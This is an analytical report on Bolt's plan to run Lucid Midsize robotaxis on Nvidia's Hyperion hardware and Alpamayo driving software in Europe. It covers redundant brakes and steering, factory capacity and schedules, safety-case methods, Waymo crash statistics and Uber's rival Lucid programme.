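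Lucid has also tried to make the car cheap to build and repair. It says its new electric drive unit, Atlas, has 30% fewer parts than the current one and costs 37% less. Lucid decided against "gigacastings", very large castings that replace many smaller body parts, because a workshop can replace a small damaged part more cheaply. It expects this to save private owners about $1,000 a year in insurance. Bolt might benefit more, because taxis spend all day in city traffic and get bumped often.

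Bolt's cars will more likely be versions of Lucid's Cosmos or Earth than of the Lunar, its two-seat robotaxi, which is still a concept. The Cosmos and Earth would also be easier to test, because a safety driver could use the ordinary controls. The Lunar has no steering wheel or pedals, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Lucid is aiming for the Lunar to get 5.5 to 6 miles per kWh and to cost about 40% less to operate than current robotaxis.

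### Why the first model is late

Lucid planned to start building the Cosmos in late 2026, but on 4 August Napoli postponed the start to 2027. He said that the factory was still taking shape and that Lucid was still testing prototypes and building up its supply chain, according to Levin's *Lucid Delays Cosmos EV To 2027 As Part Of Turnaround Plan*.

Napoli stressed quality most. He told investors that Lucid had "launched products before they were ready", The Next Web reported. Both the Air and the Gravity had software bugs, and a recall stopped Gravity shipments for nearly a month, according to Dnistran's *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory*. Quality matters more to a taxi operator than to a private owner, because a serious fault could take a fleet of 25,000 identical cars off the road on the same day.

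Even so, the factory alone would probably have forced a delay, however good the design was. In August Lucid was still installing the equipment that presses, welds and paints the bodies and had not begun production trials, so it could hardly have built the Cosmos there in volume by the end of the year.

In November Napoli told investors that production was "due in the second half of 2027", which is the best guide to the new date because it is the most recent. Levin had earlier written that production would start in early 2027 and increase in the second half, but Carscoops' *Lucid Delays Its Sub-$50K Cosmos As Part Of Sweeping Reset* (2026) reported from the same call that the plant would not be ready to build the car until the second half. Lucid plans to announce exact dates in the first quarter of 2027.

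### What an ADS-ready car needs

In October 2025 Marc Winterhoff, then Lucid's interim chief executive, said the Midsize design could already accommodate autonomous technology, according to Transport Topics' *Lucid Partners With Nvidia on Self-Driving Cars*. That month Lucid (2025) announced that it would use Nvidia's Thor computer in future midsize cars. But "accommodate" could mean anything from a space for the computer to a complete second set of brakes. Lucid did not mention backup brakes or steering in its March presentation, and Bolt and Lucid still list making the vehicle ADS-ready as their first joint task.

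Steering needs a backup because a car that can only brake may not stay in its lane. The backup can be a second electric motor, or a single motor with two sets of windings and two controllers. If one half fails on a bend, the other can keep the car on the road while it slows down.

The brakes, steering and computer all need electricity, so the car also needs two low-voltage power supplies, each with its own battery and wiring. A switch between them has to isolate a short circuit before it drains both. Particle News describes the Midsize wiring as "zonal", meaning that a few controllers each run the devices in one part of the car. This saves wire, but engineers must make sure no single controller runs both the main and the backup brakes.

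Sensor mounts have to be rigid. If a knock turns a camera by one degree, the software may place a cyclist 50 metres away almost a metre to one side, which can be enough to confuse the cycle lane with the car's own lane. The sensors also need jets of water or air to clean them, because there is no driver to wipe mud off a lens.

Finally, the driving software needs an electronic interface to control the car. Many times a second, it uses this interface to request, for example, a steering angle or a rate of braking. The car carries out each request and reports its actual speed, wheel angle and any faults. If the software requests three degrees of steering and the wheels turn only two, the car will take the bend too wide, so the software must receive that report immediately. The car must also reject commands from any computer not authorised to drive it.

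The interface also covers smaller things, such as indicators and doors. Lucid's design chief promised "mechanical, analog door handles" for the Midsize cars, and these should be simple to repair. But if a passenger leaves a door open, a driverless car has to close it or wait for someone to do so.

### When a brake fails with nobody at the wheel

Ordinary cars already have two hydraulic brake circuits, so a leak in one leaves the other working. The driver feels the pedal sink, presses harder and pulls over. In a driverless car, the automated driving system has to detect the leak, compensate for it and pull over.

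If the main brake circuit fails while a robotaxi is carrying a passenger at 50 km/h, the car first has to detect that the brake pressure is lower than the software requested. A second brake unit, with its own power and wiring, then takes over. The car has to report to the driving software how hard it can still brake, because the software must leave larger gaps and choose a safe place to stop. Once the car has stopped, the parking brake holds it, and Bolt sends a technician and another car for the passenger. The faulty car should accept no further trips until somebody has repaired it.

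The software needs to know about the fault because the car may then take longer to stop. If the car normally brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If the backup manages only 5 m/s², it needs 19 metres, and a 0.2-second delay in switching over adds nearly 3 more. From 30 km/h, the same backup can stop the car in about 7 metres. A car that kept its usual speed and gaps after the fault could hit something it would normally have avoided.

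Rare faults happen often in a large fleet. Suppose that the main brake unit fails once in 100,000 hours of driving and that 25,000 cars each drive 12 hours a day. The fleet drives 300,000 hours a day, so it has three failures daily. If the backup is equally reliable and fails independently, a car somewhere in the fleet will lose both within the same hour only about once in 90 years. But if one in every hundred main failures also disables the backup, perhaps because they share a connector, a car will lose both about once a month. These rates are invented, but they show why engineers care so much about keeping the two systems separate.

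The Gravity robotaxi is Lucid's best evidence that it can do such work. By August, nearly 100 of them were in testing in the San Francisco Bay Area and Houston with Nuro's software. Lucid had also begun to deliver "production-validation" cars, which carmakers build to check the design and the manufacturing process before regular production begins. The Midsize robotaxi needs its own parts and tests, but Lucid's engineers will already have solved many of the same problems.

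### Where Lucid would build the cars

Lucid plans to build the Midsize cars first at AMP-2, its factory in Saudi Arabia. The plant has assembled cars from kits that Lucid ships from Arizona, and the Cosmos will be the first car it builds completely. Lucid (2026) wrote in its second-quarter results that AMP-2 had moved from construction to "industrialization" (installing and adjusting the machines). Lucid expects to inaugurate the factory in early 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026).

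When Lucid announced its Saudi factory, AMP-2, in 2022, it planned for the finished plant to build up to 155,000 cars a year. Neither the August results nor 24/7 Wall St.'s report on the third quarter gives the plant's capacity when it opens. Even a tenth of the 2022 figure, 15,500 cars a year, would exceed Lucid's present output.

Lucid's AMP-1 plant in Casa Grande, Arizona, can build 90,000 cars a year, WardsAuto reported in August, and now runs at about 13% of that. But it is equipped to build the Air and the Gravity, not the Midsize cars. When an analyst asked Napoli in August whether Lucid might consolidate its manufacturing, he said the factories' specialisation limits flexibility, though Lucid was reviewing all options, according to the financial site Barchart. A separate pilot line in Coolidge, Arizona, builds the Midsize prototypes and Atlas drive units, but it is for testing a design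 and could not supply a large fleet.

AMP-2 is well placed to supply Europe. It is near a port on the Red Sea, and ships can reach the Mediterranean through the Suez Canal without passing through the Strait of Hormuz or the southern end of the Red Sea. Parts from Asia may still have to come through the southern end, and Lucid lists conflict in the region among its risks. A large car carrier holds several thousand cars, so Bolt's whole fleet would fill only a handful of ships.

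Customs would cause Bolt more trouble. The EU's standard duty on imported cars is 10%, which would add $4,000 to a car with a customs value of $40,000, or $100 million for 25,000 of them. A trade agreement with Saudi Arabia could remove this cost, and so could final assembly in Europe if the duty on parts were low enough. The cars also need European type approval, which certifies that the design meets the rules. Lucid would need spare parts and trained mechanics in every city Bolt serves.

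### How far production has to rise

Lucid built 2,954 cars in the third quarter of 2026, or about 11,800 a year at that rate. Building Bolt's 25,000 cars would take about two years of Lucid's entire output. Uber's programme covers at least 35,000 Lucids, so the two programmes together would need at least 60,000 cars, or about five years of output.

The result depends heavily on which period one chooses:

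| Rate of production | Cars a year | Time for Bolt's 25,000 | Time for Bolt's and Uber's 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 11,816 | 2.1 years | 5.1 years |
| First nine months of 2026 | 17,637 | 1.4 years | 3.4 years |
| First quarter of 2026 | 22,000 | 1.1 years | 2.7 years |
| AMP-1 at full capacity | 90,000 | 3.3 months | 8 months |

The third quarter is a poor basis for a forecast because Lucid cut production on purpose. In the first half of the year it built 3,228 more cars than it delivered, and in June it dropped one of the two shifts at AMP-1, its Arizona factory. In the third quarter it delivered 852 more cars than it built, according to *Lucid (LCID) Q3 deliveries drop 7% as it slashes production by 38%* (Lambert, 2026). Lucid has had trouble selling its cars rather than building enough of them, and a large robotaxi order would help with sales. The Midsize cars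 will also come from a different factory, so the pace in Arizona is little guide to how fast Lucid can build them.

The comparison is still a fair measure of how much Lucid has to grow. To deliver the 60,000 robotaxis evenly over five years, it would have to build 12,000 a year, slightly more than its entire present output. It would also have to build cars for private buyers. Lucid had planned to build 25,000 to 27,000 cars in 2026 but withdrew that target, and in nine months it built 13,228. Its factory is large enough, but Lucid has never shown that it can sustain the production it now needs.

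### The earliest plausible schedule

A carmaker first builds prototypes to test the design. During validation, it checks that they meet the requirements, for instance in crashes and extreme cold. In pilot production, it builds a small number of cars with the tools and methods it will use in the factory, and corrects the faults that appear. Volume production comes last, though the stages often overlap.

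Development of the ordinary Cosmos is well advanced. Lucid has run crash-certification and durability tests, and cold-weather tests in New Zealand. In early October somebody photographed a camouflaged prototype on a California motorway, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Lucid's $50,000 Cosmos spotted testing in California after 2027 delay*. By November pilot production had entered its final phase, according to Potter. For Bolt's version, Lucid must then repeat some of this work with backup controls, sensors and driving software.

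The Gravity programme gives a rough idea of how long it takes to bring a Lucid robotaxi into production. Lucid, Uber and Nuro announced it in July 2025, and as of August 2026 they planned to start increasing production in January 2027, about 18 months after the announcement. The Gravity was already on sale when they started. If Lucid began building the Cosmos in October 2027 and needed another 18 months for the robotaxi, the robotaxi would reach volume production in about April 2029. Lucid and Bolt could save time by developing the robotaxi alongside the ordinary car, but nobody has yet run their combination of car and software as a driverless taxi.

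| Stage | Earliest date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos prototypes in validation | Under way by August 2026 | Lucid |
| AMP-2 opens | Early 2027 | Lucid's plan |
| Lucid test cars collect data in Madrid | 2027 | Bolt's plan |
| Cosmos production starts | Second half of 2027 | Lucid's plan |
| ADS-ready Midsize prototypes | Late 2027 | Inferred |
| First self-driving Midsize cars | 2028 | Napoli's earliest date |
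| Pilot batch for Bolt | Second half of 2028 | Inferred |
| Volume production for Bolt | Spring 2029 | Inferred from the Gravity programme |

The Madrid cars only need to record traffic while a person drives, so they could come before the ADS-ready prototypes. If the Madrid cars arrive early in 2027, they will have to be Airs, Gravitys or Midsize prototypes, since Lucid will not yet be building the Cosmos for customers.

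On this schedule Bolt might receive 500 cars in 2028, 2,500 in 2029, 5,000 in 2030, 8,000 in 2031 and 9,000 in 2032, for a total of 25,000. These yearly numbers are illustrative and assume that Bolt has the money, permits and working software by then. Even if deliveries slipped by another two years, the last cars would arrive in 2034, before the 2035 date for Bolt's larger goal of 100,000 vehicles.

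Lucid has much less time to spare. It expects its money to last into the fourth quarter of 2027, so if the Cosmos were delayed by even six months, Lucid would probably need more money before selling any.

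## Nvidia Hyperion and the missing driving software

Bolt has chosen Nvidia's Alpamayo Stack to drive the Lucids, but the two companies still have to adapt the software to European roads, make it work in the car and show that it is safe with nobody at the wheel. So far, Nvidia's software has progressed much further in cars with an attentive driver than in cars without one.

### The layers of an automated driving system

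Sensors are the bottom layer. Cameras can read signs and brake lights but measure distance poorly. Radar measures distance and speed well, even in fog, but gives only a rough outline of an object. Lidar gives a much sharper outline. Ultrasonic sensors work over a few metres and help mainly with parking. Engineers combine several types because a low sun, for example, can dazzle a camera but not affect radar.

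The onboard computer processes the readings, and the operating software manages the computer, much as a phone's operating system does. The software also records when each sensor took its reading. If the car combined a radar reading with a camera image from 0.1 seconds earlier, a cyclist riding at 20 km/h would appear in two places about half a metre apart.

The driving software then uses the readings to plan the car's path. If it cannot solve a problem, the car can request help from remote assistants in a control room. If a broken-down lorry blocks the street, an assistant might look at the camera images and allow the car to cross a solid line. Assistants normally leave the steering to the car, because mobile networks add a delay. If the delay is half a second, a car at 50 km/h moves 7 metres before a command arrives, so an assistant can't help in a sudden emergency.

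| Layer | Source for Bolt's Lucids |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Hyperion sets the number and type |
| Onboard computer | Hyperion |
| Operating software | Hyperion |
| Driving software | Nvidia's Alpamayo Stack, which Bolt chose separately |
| Remote assistance | Probably Bolt, as the fleet's operator |

### What Hyperion supplies

Nvidia has not always defined Hyperion the same way. In June, NVIDIA (2026) counted its driving software as part of Hyperion, but NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Solutions* describes a platform of sensors and computers that customers combine with the Alpamayo Stack. Potter explains in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that carmakers can use Hyperion with either Nvidia's driving software or their own. This narrower definition fits the Bolt deal better, since Bolt announced Hyperion in September and the driving software a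 month later.

The current version, Hyperion 10, has 14 outward-facing cameras, nine radars, one lidar, 12 ultrasonic sensors, four cameras inside the car and a set of external microphones, according to Nvidia. Its computer has two Thor chips, each of which can do up to 1,000 trillion operations a second with 8-bit whole numbers, or 2,000 trillion with less precise 4-bit numbers. The two chips in the older Hyperion 8 could do about 508 trillion between them, roughly a quarter of Hyperion 10's 8-bit total. Nvidia rated Hyperion 8 only up to Level 3.

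More computing power lets the car run larger AI models, but it does not measure how well they drive. Carmakers can "adopt or adapt" the sensor set, according to Counterpoint Research's *NVIDIA Advances Frontier of Level 4 Autonomous Driving*. Lucid and Bolt might want to add a second lidar, because one mounted above the windscreen would not detect objects behind the car.

DriveOS, part of the operating software, runs the chips and handles the sensor data, and developers build driving functions on top of it with a toolkit called DriveWorks, according to Turing Post. Another part, Halos OS, adds safety functions.

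Nvidia also advertises that Hyperion meets the requirements of ASIL D, the strictest level in ISO 26262, an international standard for vehicle electronics. The standard covers malfunctions, such as a damaged chip sending the wrong braking command. A computer that isn't malfunctioning can still mistake a cyclist for a signpost, so meeting ASIL D is little evidence of how well the software interprets traffic. Lucid remains responsible for the car's backup brakes and steering, which Hyperion does not include.

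### A cyclist behind a van

Suppose a robotaxi driving through Madrid at 50 km/h approaches a delivery van parked on the right. The sensors detect the van but not what is behind it. The driving software predicts that somebody might step out, slows the car to 30 km/h and moves it slightly to the left.

The front wheel of a bicycle then appears 12 metres ahead. The cameras and lidar detect it, and the operating software passes their readings to the driving software. The driving software has to recognise a cyclist from a wheel and part of an arm, and estimate where the bicycle will be over the next two seconds. It compares the possible responses. Swerving left would put the car in front of an oncoming bus, so the software commands hard braking and checks that the car is slowing as expected. The car might request remote assistance afterwards, for instance if the cyclist has fallen off and the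 software cannot determine when to move on.

If all this takes 0.3 seconds and the car then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops from 30 km/h in just under 7 metres, about 5 metres short of the bicycle. If it had not slowed down for the van and had still been doing 50 km/h, it would have hit the cyclist at about 30 km/h. Faster reactions would not have prevented the collision, because braking from 50 km/h takes just over 12 metres even if it begins instantly.

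Nvidia developed its Alpamayo models partly for this kind of judgement. These vision-language-action models take in video and produce both written reasoning and a path for the car to follow. In slides from January, NVIDIA (2026) gave the example of a ball rolling into the street. Alpamayo's reasoning was that a child or pet might follow the ball, so the car should slow down and prepare to stop. It also included parked cars as a reason to watch for sudden movements.

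Nvidia argues that these explanations make the car's decisions "transparent and auditable". They should help engineers find mistakes, but a sensible explanation does not prove that the model acted for that reason. Engineers could check by rerunning a simulated scene without the ball. If the car still slowed down just as much, the ball was probably not the reason.

One of the models, Alpamayo 2 Edge, is small enough to run inside the car, and Nvidia designed it to run ten times a second, 凤凰网 reported. At 50 km/h the car moves 1.4 metres between runs.

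Nvidia pairs the AI model with more conventional software for perception and planning, and calls the combination a "dual-stack architecture". If Alpamayo chose a path too close to the cyclist, the conventional software could substitute a safer one. But both would use the same sensors, so neither could react to a cyclist that no sensor had detected.

### How Nvidia trains and tests its models

Nvidia uses large models to help develop the smaller ones that run in cars. In June, NVIDIA (2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. The smaller Alpamayo 2 Edge has 2 billion. Developers can run the large model on recordings in a data centre and then train a small one to produce similar outputs, a method called distillation. They can also use the large model to label recordings, such as by marking which object made a driver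 brake. Distillation can lose some of the large model's ability, especially in rare situations, so developers have to test the small model that will drive the car.

Omniverse is Nvidia's simulation software. One of its tools, NuRec, turns a recording of a real street into a three-dimensional scene. It uses Gaussian splatting, which builds the scene from a very large number of soft-edged blobs and adjusts their position, shape and colour until the scene looks like the original images. Developers can then move the simulated car and see the street from positions the real car never occupied.

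Cosmos is a family of AI models that developers use to search recordings and generate new ones. For example, they might find a clip of a cyclist in sunshine and create versions with rain or darkness. 凤凰网 reported that a recent Cosmos model can generate lidar data as well as views from several cameras.

Developers can use a recording for training in two ways. In open-loop training, the model predicts how to drive at each moment in the clip, but the clip continues as it did in real life. Suppose the model steers 2 cm too far to the right every tenth of a second. The errors don't add up, because the next image shows the car where the human driver put it. In closed-loop training, the simulated car goes where the model steers it, so after three seconds it is 60 cm off course and perhaps touching a parked car. Nvidia's AlpaSim provides this simulation, and another tool, AlpaGym, uses it to train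 models on the results of their own actions.

Simulation can mislead developers if the simulated people behave unrealistically. If simulated cyclists always brake when a car approaches, the software may learn to push through gaps that a real cyclist would not leave. To discover such errors, developers need recordings of real traffic, some of which Bolt hopes to provide.

### What Bolt's data would add

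When Bolt and Nvidia became partners in March, Bolt said its fleet data would feed a "learning engine" for self-driving cars, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA and Bolt team up for European robotaxis*. Bolt would use Cosmos to search and organise the data, Omniverse to recreate real drives, and Cosmos again to generate more examples. Alpamayo would then learn from the results how to drive in European cities. Bolt also promised open-source tools and benchmarks, which, if published, could help outsiders compare systems.

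heise online's *Bolt relies on Nvidia technology for robotaxis* called the partnership "vague" at the time because the companies gave no concrete steps or timetable. The partnership became more concrete in October with the plan to record driving in Madrid. The recordings should give Bolt the training material that its app's trip records lack, but they will also show faces and number plates. Bolt has said it will follow European privacy law.

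As an invented example, suppose Bolt runs 20 test cars for eight hours a day, 200 days a year. That gives 32,000 hours of recordings. If a car meets a cyclist coming out from behind a vehicle once every 500 hours, Bolt will have 64 examples. Nvidia's tools could turn these into thousands by changing the speed, the light or the size of the vehicle. But if none of the 64 cyclists was riding the wrong way down the street, the developers would have to think of that case themselves or find it in another city's data.

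Some of the recordings could still be useful if Bolt later changed cars. Nvidia says NuRec can adapt a recorded scene to different sensor arrangements. This matters for Madrid, where the first test cars may be a different model from the final robotaxi.

### Nvidia and the alternatives

Bolt could have used driving software from Nvidia or another developer, or written its own. It has chosen Nvidia's for the Lucids, but Hyperion can run other companies' software, so the alternatives still matter if Nvidia is late.

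| Developer | Link to Bolt or Lucid | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Bolt's choice for the Lucids | Supervised driving in Mercedes cars; robotaxis with Uber due in 2027 |
| Pony.ai | Drives Bolt's test cars in Luxembourg | Driverless taxi services in China |
| Nuro | Drives Uber's Lucid Gravity cars | Testing in the United States |
| Wayve | None announced; works with Stellantis and Nvidia | Developing a Level 4 vehicle with Nissan on Hyperion |
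| Bolt | Sets the requirements and helps adapt Nvidia's software | No complete driving software announced |

Nvidia's best evidence comes from the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which uses DRIVE AV. This seems to be an earlier name for the Alpamayo Stack, since Nvidia describes both as a combination of AI and conventional driving software. In the CLA, the software offers supervised Level 2++ driving. Mercedes expects approval soon for a version that can drive from start to destination in German cities, 凤凰网 reported, but this is also driver assistance. Nvidia should learn a lot about European streets from it, but it would not show that the car can drive without supervision.

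A better test will come in the United States, where Nvidia and Uber plan to start a robotaxi fleet that runs entirely on Nvidia's software. It is due to launch in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in the first half of 2027 and reach 28 cities by 2028 (NVIDIA, 2026). If those cars carry passengers without a safety driver, Bolt will have much stronger evidence for its choice before its own Lucids are ready. Potter wrote that none of the projects Nvidia presented in Berlin was running as a full commercial service.

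Lucid also has a reason to prefer Nvidia. In October 2025, it announced plans to use DRIVE AV for driver assistance in its private cars, including the Midsize models. Its engineers will therefore have to connect Nvidia's software to the car's brakes and steering anyway, though a Level 4 version will need extra work.

Pony.ai would have been the stronger choice on readiness alone. It runs thousands of robotaxis, already works with Bolt, and is listed by Counterpoint Research among the developers whose software Hyperion can host. Nuro has more experience with Lucid's cars, but its programme with Uber is in the United States and uses the larger Gravity.

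Wayve, a British company, would come closest to Markus Villig's wish for a European partner. *Wayve, Stellantis and Nvidia team up with France on self-driving cars* (Popa, 2026) reported that the three companies would work with the French government to bring self-driving cars to France and speed up their arrival across the EU. Nvidia therefore supports a possible replacement for its own driving software. Uber similarly planned to start a robotaxi programme in Munich in 2026 using Hyperion hardware with software from another developer, Autobrains.

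Bolt is the least likely to write the software. It could start with Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA has released for commercial use, and train it further on its own recordings. But it would also need conventional software to run alongside the model, a way to detect failures, and a large engineering team to maintain the whole system.

### How developers build a safety case

A safety case starts with a specific claim, for example that a Lucid can safely carry passengers in central Madrid with nobody at the wheel. The developers break this into smaller claims, such as that the car detects cyclists, stops safely after a fault and recognises when the weather is outside its operational design domain. Another is that the control room answers calls for help quickly. Each claim needs evidence, and somebody has to look for reasons it might be false.

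Developers might begin by simulating 100,000 encounters with the cyclist behind the van. They would vary the bicycle's speed, the width of the gap and the light, and look for combinations that end in a collision. They would then correct the software and run the whole set again, because a fix for cyclists could make the car brake needlessly for shadows.

Track tests show whether the simulation is accurate. The team pulls a dummy bicycle out from behind a real van and measures the car's stopping distance. If the simulation predicted 7 metres and the car needs 9, the engineers have to correct their model of the car and repeat the simulations. The track can also show problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as a reflection from wet tarmac.

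A clean result on the track is limited evidence of safety. If the car avoids the dummy in 1,000 independent runs, the developers can only be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time, because a car with a 0.3% failure rate would have about a 5% chance of passing every run. If each of 25,000 robotaxis met such a cyclist once a month, that failure rate would mean about 75 collisions a month. Developers therefore also need the simulations, and good reasons to trust them.

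The next step is to drive on public roads with a trained operator in the car. When the operator takes over, engineers can replay the scene in simulation to find out what the car would have done. The number of interventions is hard to interpret by itself, because a cautious operator takes over more often and an easy route needs fewer interventions.

Driverless operation normally starts with a few cars in a small area, often without passengers. The operator adds cars, streets and hours as results come in, and should decide in advance what would make it stop. It also has to update the safety case after every important software change.

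In October, Nvidia announced Halos SAFE, a framework for organising this evidence. It connects simulations, hardware tests, road trials and fleet monitoring through shared scenarios and targets, so that a regulator can trace a safety claim to particular tests. Potter reported that the German testing company TÜV Rheinland helped develop it. The framework can make gaps in the evidence easier to find, but Bolt and Nvidia still have to do the tests, and the authorities will apply their own legal standards.

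### Why results do not transfer automatically

The same software can drive differently in another car. A camera 1.7 metres above the road can see over a parked car 1.5 metres high, whereas a camera at 1.4 metres cannot. A heavier car may take longer to stop, and one with slower steering may take a bend wider. Hyperion reduces these differences by giving each car a similar computer and sensors, but it doesn't remove them. The Lucid team could therefore reuse many tests from the safety case for a Mercedes with a driver, or for one of Uber's robotaxis, but it couldn't reuse the results.

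Cities also differ. Software trained on wide American streets may rarely have encountered motorcycles riding between lanes of traffic, as they do in Madrid. Even within one city, a new district can add tram tracks or a confusing roundabout. Developers can reuse the parts of the safety case that still apply, such as those covering a broken camera, and concentrate on what is new. Bolt and Nvidia seem to be taking this approach, since their plan starts in Madrid and moves to Germany later.

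### The crash record of driverless cars

The best published evidence on crashes comes from Waymo, because its cars have driven so many miles with no one at the wheel. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million driverless miles (91 million km) in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to the end of January 2025. They compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in similar vehicles.

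Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. They had 96% fewer injury-causing crashes with other vehicles at junctions, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo did not do significantly worse than people in any of the 11 types of crash studied. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Waymo staff wrote the study and the company supplied the mileage, although the crash reports came from a public federal database. People do not report every minor crash to the police, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing from the human figures. The human group also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. That is the right comparison for road safety as a whole, but a sober taxi driver would probably be harder to beat.

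Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses, which is illegal in the United States because children may be crossing. Some crashes are also hard for any driver to avoid. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV. According to Waymo, the car had braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph, and the child had minor injuries.

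The results show that a driverless car can be much safer than an average American driver, but they do not establish this for a Lucid running Nvidia's software. The comparison would also change in Europe, where several countries have far fewer road deaths per kilometre than the United States. If a robotaxi had 80% fewer serious crashes than American drivers, and drivers in a European city had half as many as Americans, the robotaxi would have 60% fewer than the city's drivers.

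Bolt will need its own safety record, and collecting enough data on deaths will take a long time. Suppose human drivers in a city cause one death for every 200 million km. Bolt's cars would have to drive about 600 million km without a death before Bolt could be 95% confident that they caused fewer deaths per kilometre. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 200 km a day, would take 82 years to drive that far. All 25,000 cars would take only four months, but Bolt has to decide whether the cars are safe enough long before it has that many on the road.

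## Lucid as a supplier of robotaxis to Uber and Bolt

Bolt and Nvidia will need years to adapt their software and prove it safe, and Lucid has to stay in business in the meantime. Lucid hopes selling robotaxis will help. Bolt would be its second large robotaxi customer, after Uber, which has invested $500 million in Lucid and agreed to buy at least 35,000 cars. But Uber also competes with Bolt, and Lucid still relies on a Saudi state fund for much of its funding.

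### From 20,000 cars to 35,000

In July 2025 Uber committed to at least 20,000 Gravity SUVs over six years and agreed to invest $300 million in Lucid. Lucid fits Nuro's computer and sensors on its own assembly line, and Nuro's driving software is installed when Uber puts the car into service. The Financial Times valued the commitment at about $2 billion, according to Durán's *Uber signs multibillion-dollar deal for 20,000 robotaxis and 5% stake in Lucid*. That is about $100,000 per car, including Nuro's sensors. Lucid's shares rose by as much as 47% the day the deal was announced, far more than on the Bolt news, but Uber was also investing in Lucid, so the orders alone may not explain the difference.

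Uber's public statement in 2025 was worded as cautiously as Bolt's in 2026, but Uber and Lucid had signed a vehicle production agreement the day before, according to Lucid's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator. Since a company can use cautious wording even when it has signed a purchase contract, Bolt's choice of verb is weaker evidence than it first appears that it has not ordered vehicles. 财联社's report that Bolt signed only a memorandum of understanding is better evidence.

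Uber and Lucid signed a second production agreement in April 2026. Uber and its fleet operators agreed to buy at least 25,000 robotaxis on the Midsize platform, the same number as Bolt's target, over the six years after production starts. The companies aim to start production in late 2028. The first contract let Uber offset some of the new cars against its original commitment of 20,000 Gravitys, so its total commitment rose to 35,000. By subtraction, Uber now has to take only 10,000 Gravitys. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in a statement published by O'Melveny (2026) that the Midsize platform offered a clearer path to "stronger unit economics", meaning roughly that each car should earn more relative to its cost.

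Uber's guarantee depends on Lucid continuing to build the ordinary Midsize cars, meeting quality thresholds and delivering the robotaxis on time. For purchases outside the United States, Lucid also has to obtain and keep the necessary permits. The contract therefore protects Lucid much less if it falls behind than if Uber changes its mind.

The late-2028 target looks tighter than it did in April, because the delay to the Cosmos has cut the time between the ordinary car and the robotaxi version from about two years to about 12 to 18 months.

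| | Uber | Bolt |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Conditional guarantee to buy at least 35,000 | Target of at least 25,000, with no announced order |
| Cars | At least 25,000 Midsize, the rest Gravity | Midsize |
| Investment in Lucid | $500 million | None announced |
| Driving software | Nuro | Nvidia |
| Owner of the cars | Uber or its fleet partners | Bolt |
| Exclusivity | Uber's cars serve only Uber's customers | None announced |
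| Region | Worldwide, starting in the San Francisco Bay Area | Europe |
| First public rides | First quarter of 2027, in Gravitys | No date |
| Midsize robotaxi production | Late 2028 | No date |

### Where the Uber service stands

The public cannot yet book a Lucid robotaxi. On 24 November 2026, Lucid, Uber and Nuro announced that they had begun testing Gravity robotaxis on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. Kothari reports in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that the first tests cover Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, south of San Francisco, with a fleet of more than 100 cars.

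Employees will take the first driverless rides. The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi* reports that some Uber staff have been riding in the cars since April with a safety operator at the wheel. The partners expect to open the service to the public in the first quarter of 2027. In January they were aiming for the end of 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Uber's Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver's seat empty* (2026), so the launch would be up to three months late, a small delay compared with those of earlier robotaxi plans.

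Houston is further behind. The cars there still have safety operators, and the partners planned to start the service in mid-2027, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Uber, Nuro, Lucid plan Houston robo-taxi rollout by 2027*.

The driverless tests are good news for Bolt because they show that Lucid and Nuro now trust a Lucid's brakes, steering and power supply enough to run it on public roads without a human backup, only 16 months after they announced the programme. But Bolt's programme doesn't start with a car already on sale or a partner with several years' experience of running driverless vehicles, as theirs did.

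Uber has other suppliers. On 2 December it began offering fully driverless rides in Las Vegas with Motional, a company owned by Hyundai (Broderick, 2026, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*). It also offers Waymo's cars in some cities, but Uber and Waymo's exclusive arrangement in Austin and Atlanta will end in 2028 because Waymo plans to move to its own app there. Villig wants Bolt to own its robotaxis to avoid this kind of loss, and Uber has the same reason to want its own Lucids.

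### Two rivals, one carmaker

The partners in the Uber programme said in July 2025 that they planned to enter dozens of markets around the world, and the April contract has terms for purchases outside the United States. Reuters, in the report carried by Claims Journal, therefore described the programme too narrowly when it called it a "US robotaxi partnership".

Lucid also wants to supply robotaxis to Uber in Europe. *Lucid Eyes Rolling Out Gravity SUVs As Robotaxis On Uber In Europe* (Ashraf, 2026) reports that Marc Winterhoff, then Lucid's interim chief executive, told a Financial Times conference in May 2026 that "certain countries in Europe are high on the list". He said the partners' teams were already working on it. Nuro announced the same day that it was opening a base near Munich. Lucid announced its plan with Bolt four months later, and Bolt has since named Germany as one of its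 next markets after Madrid. Uber and Bolt could therefore compete in the same German city with cars from the same factory.

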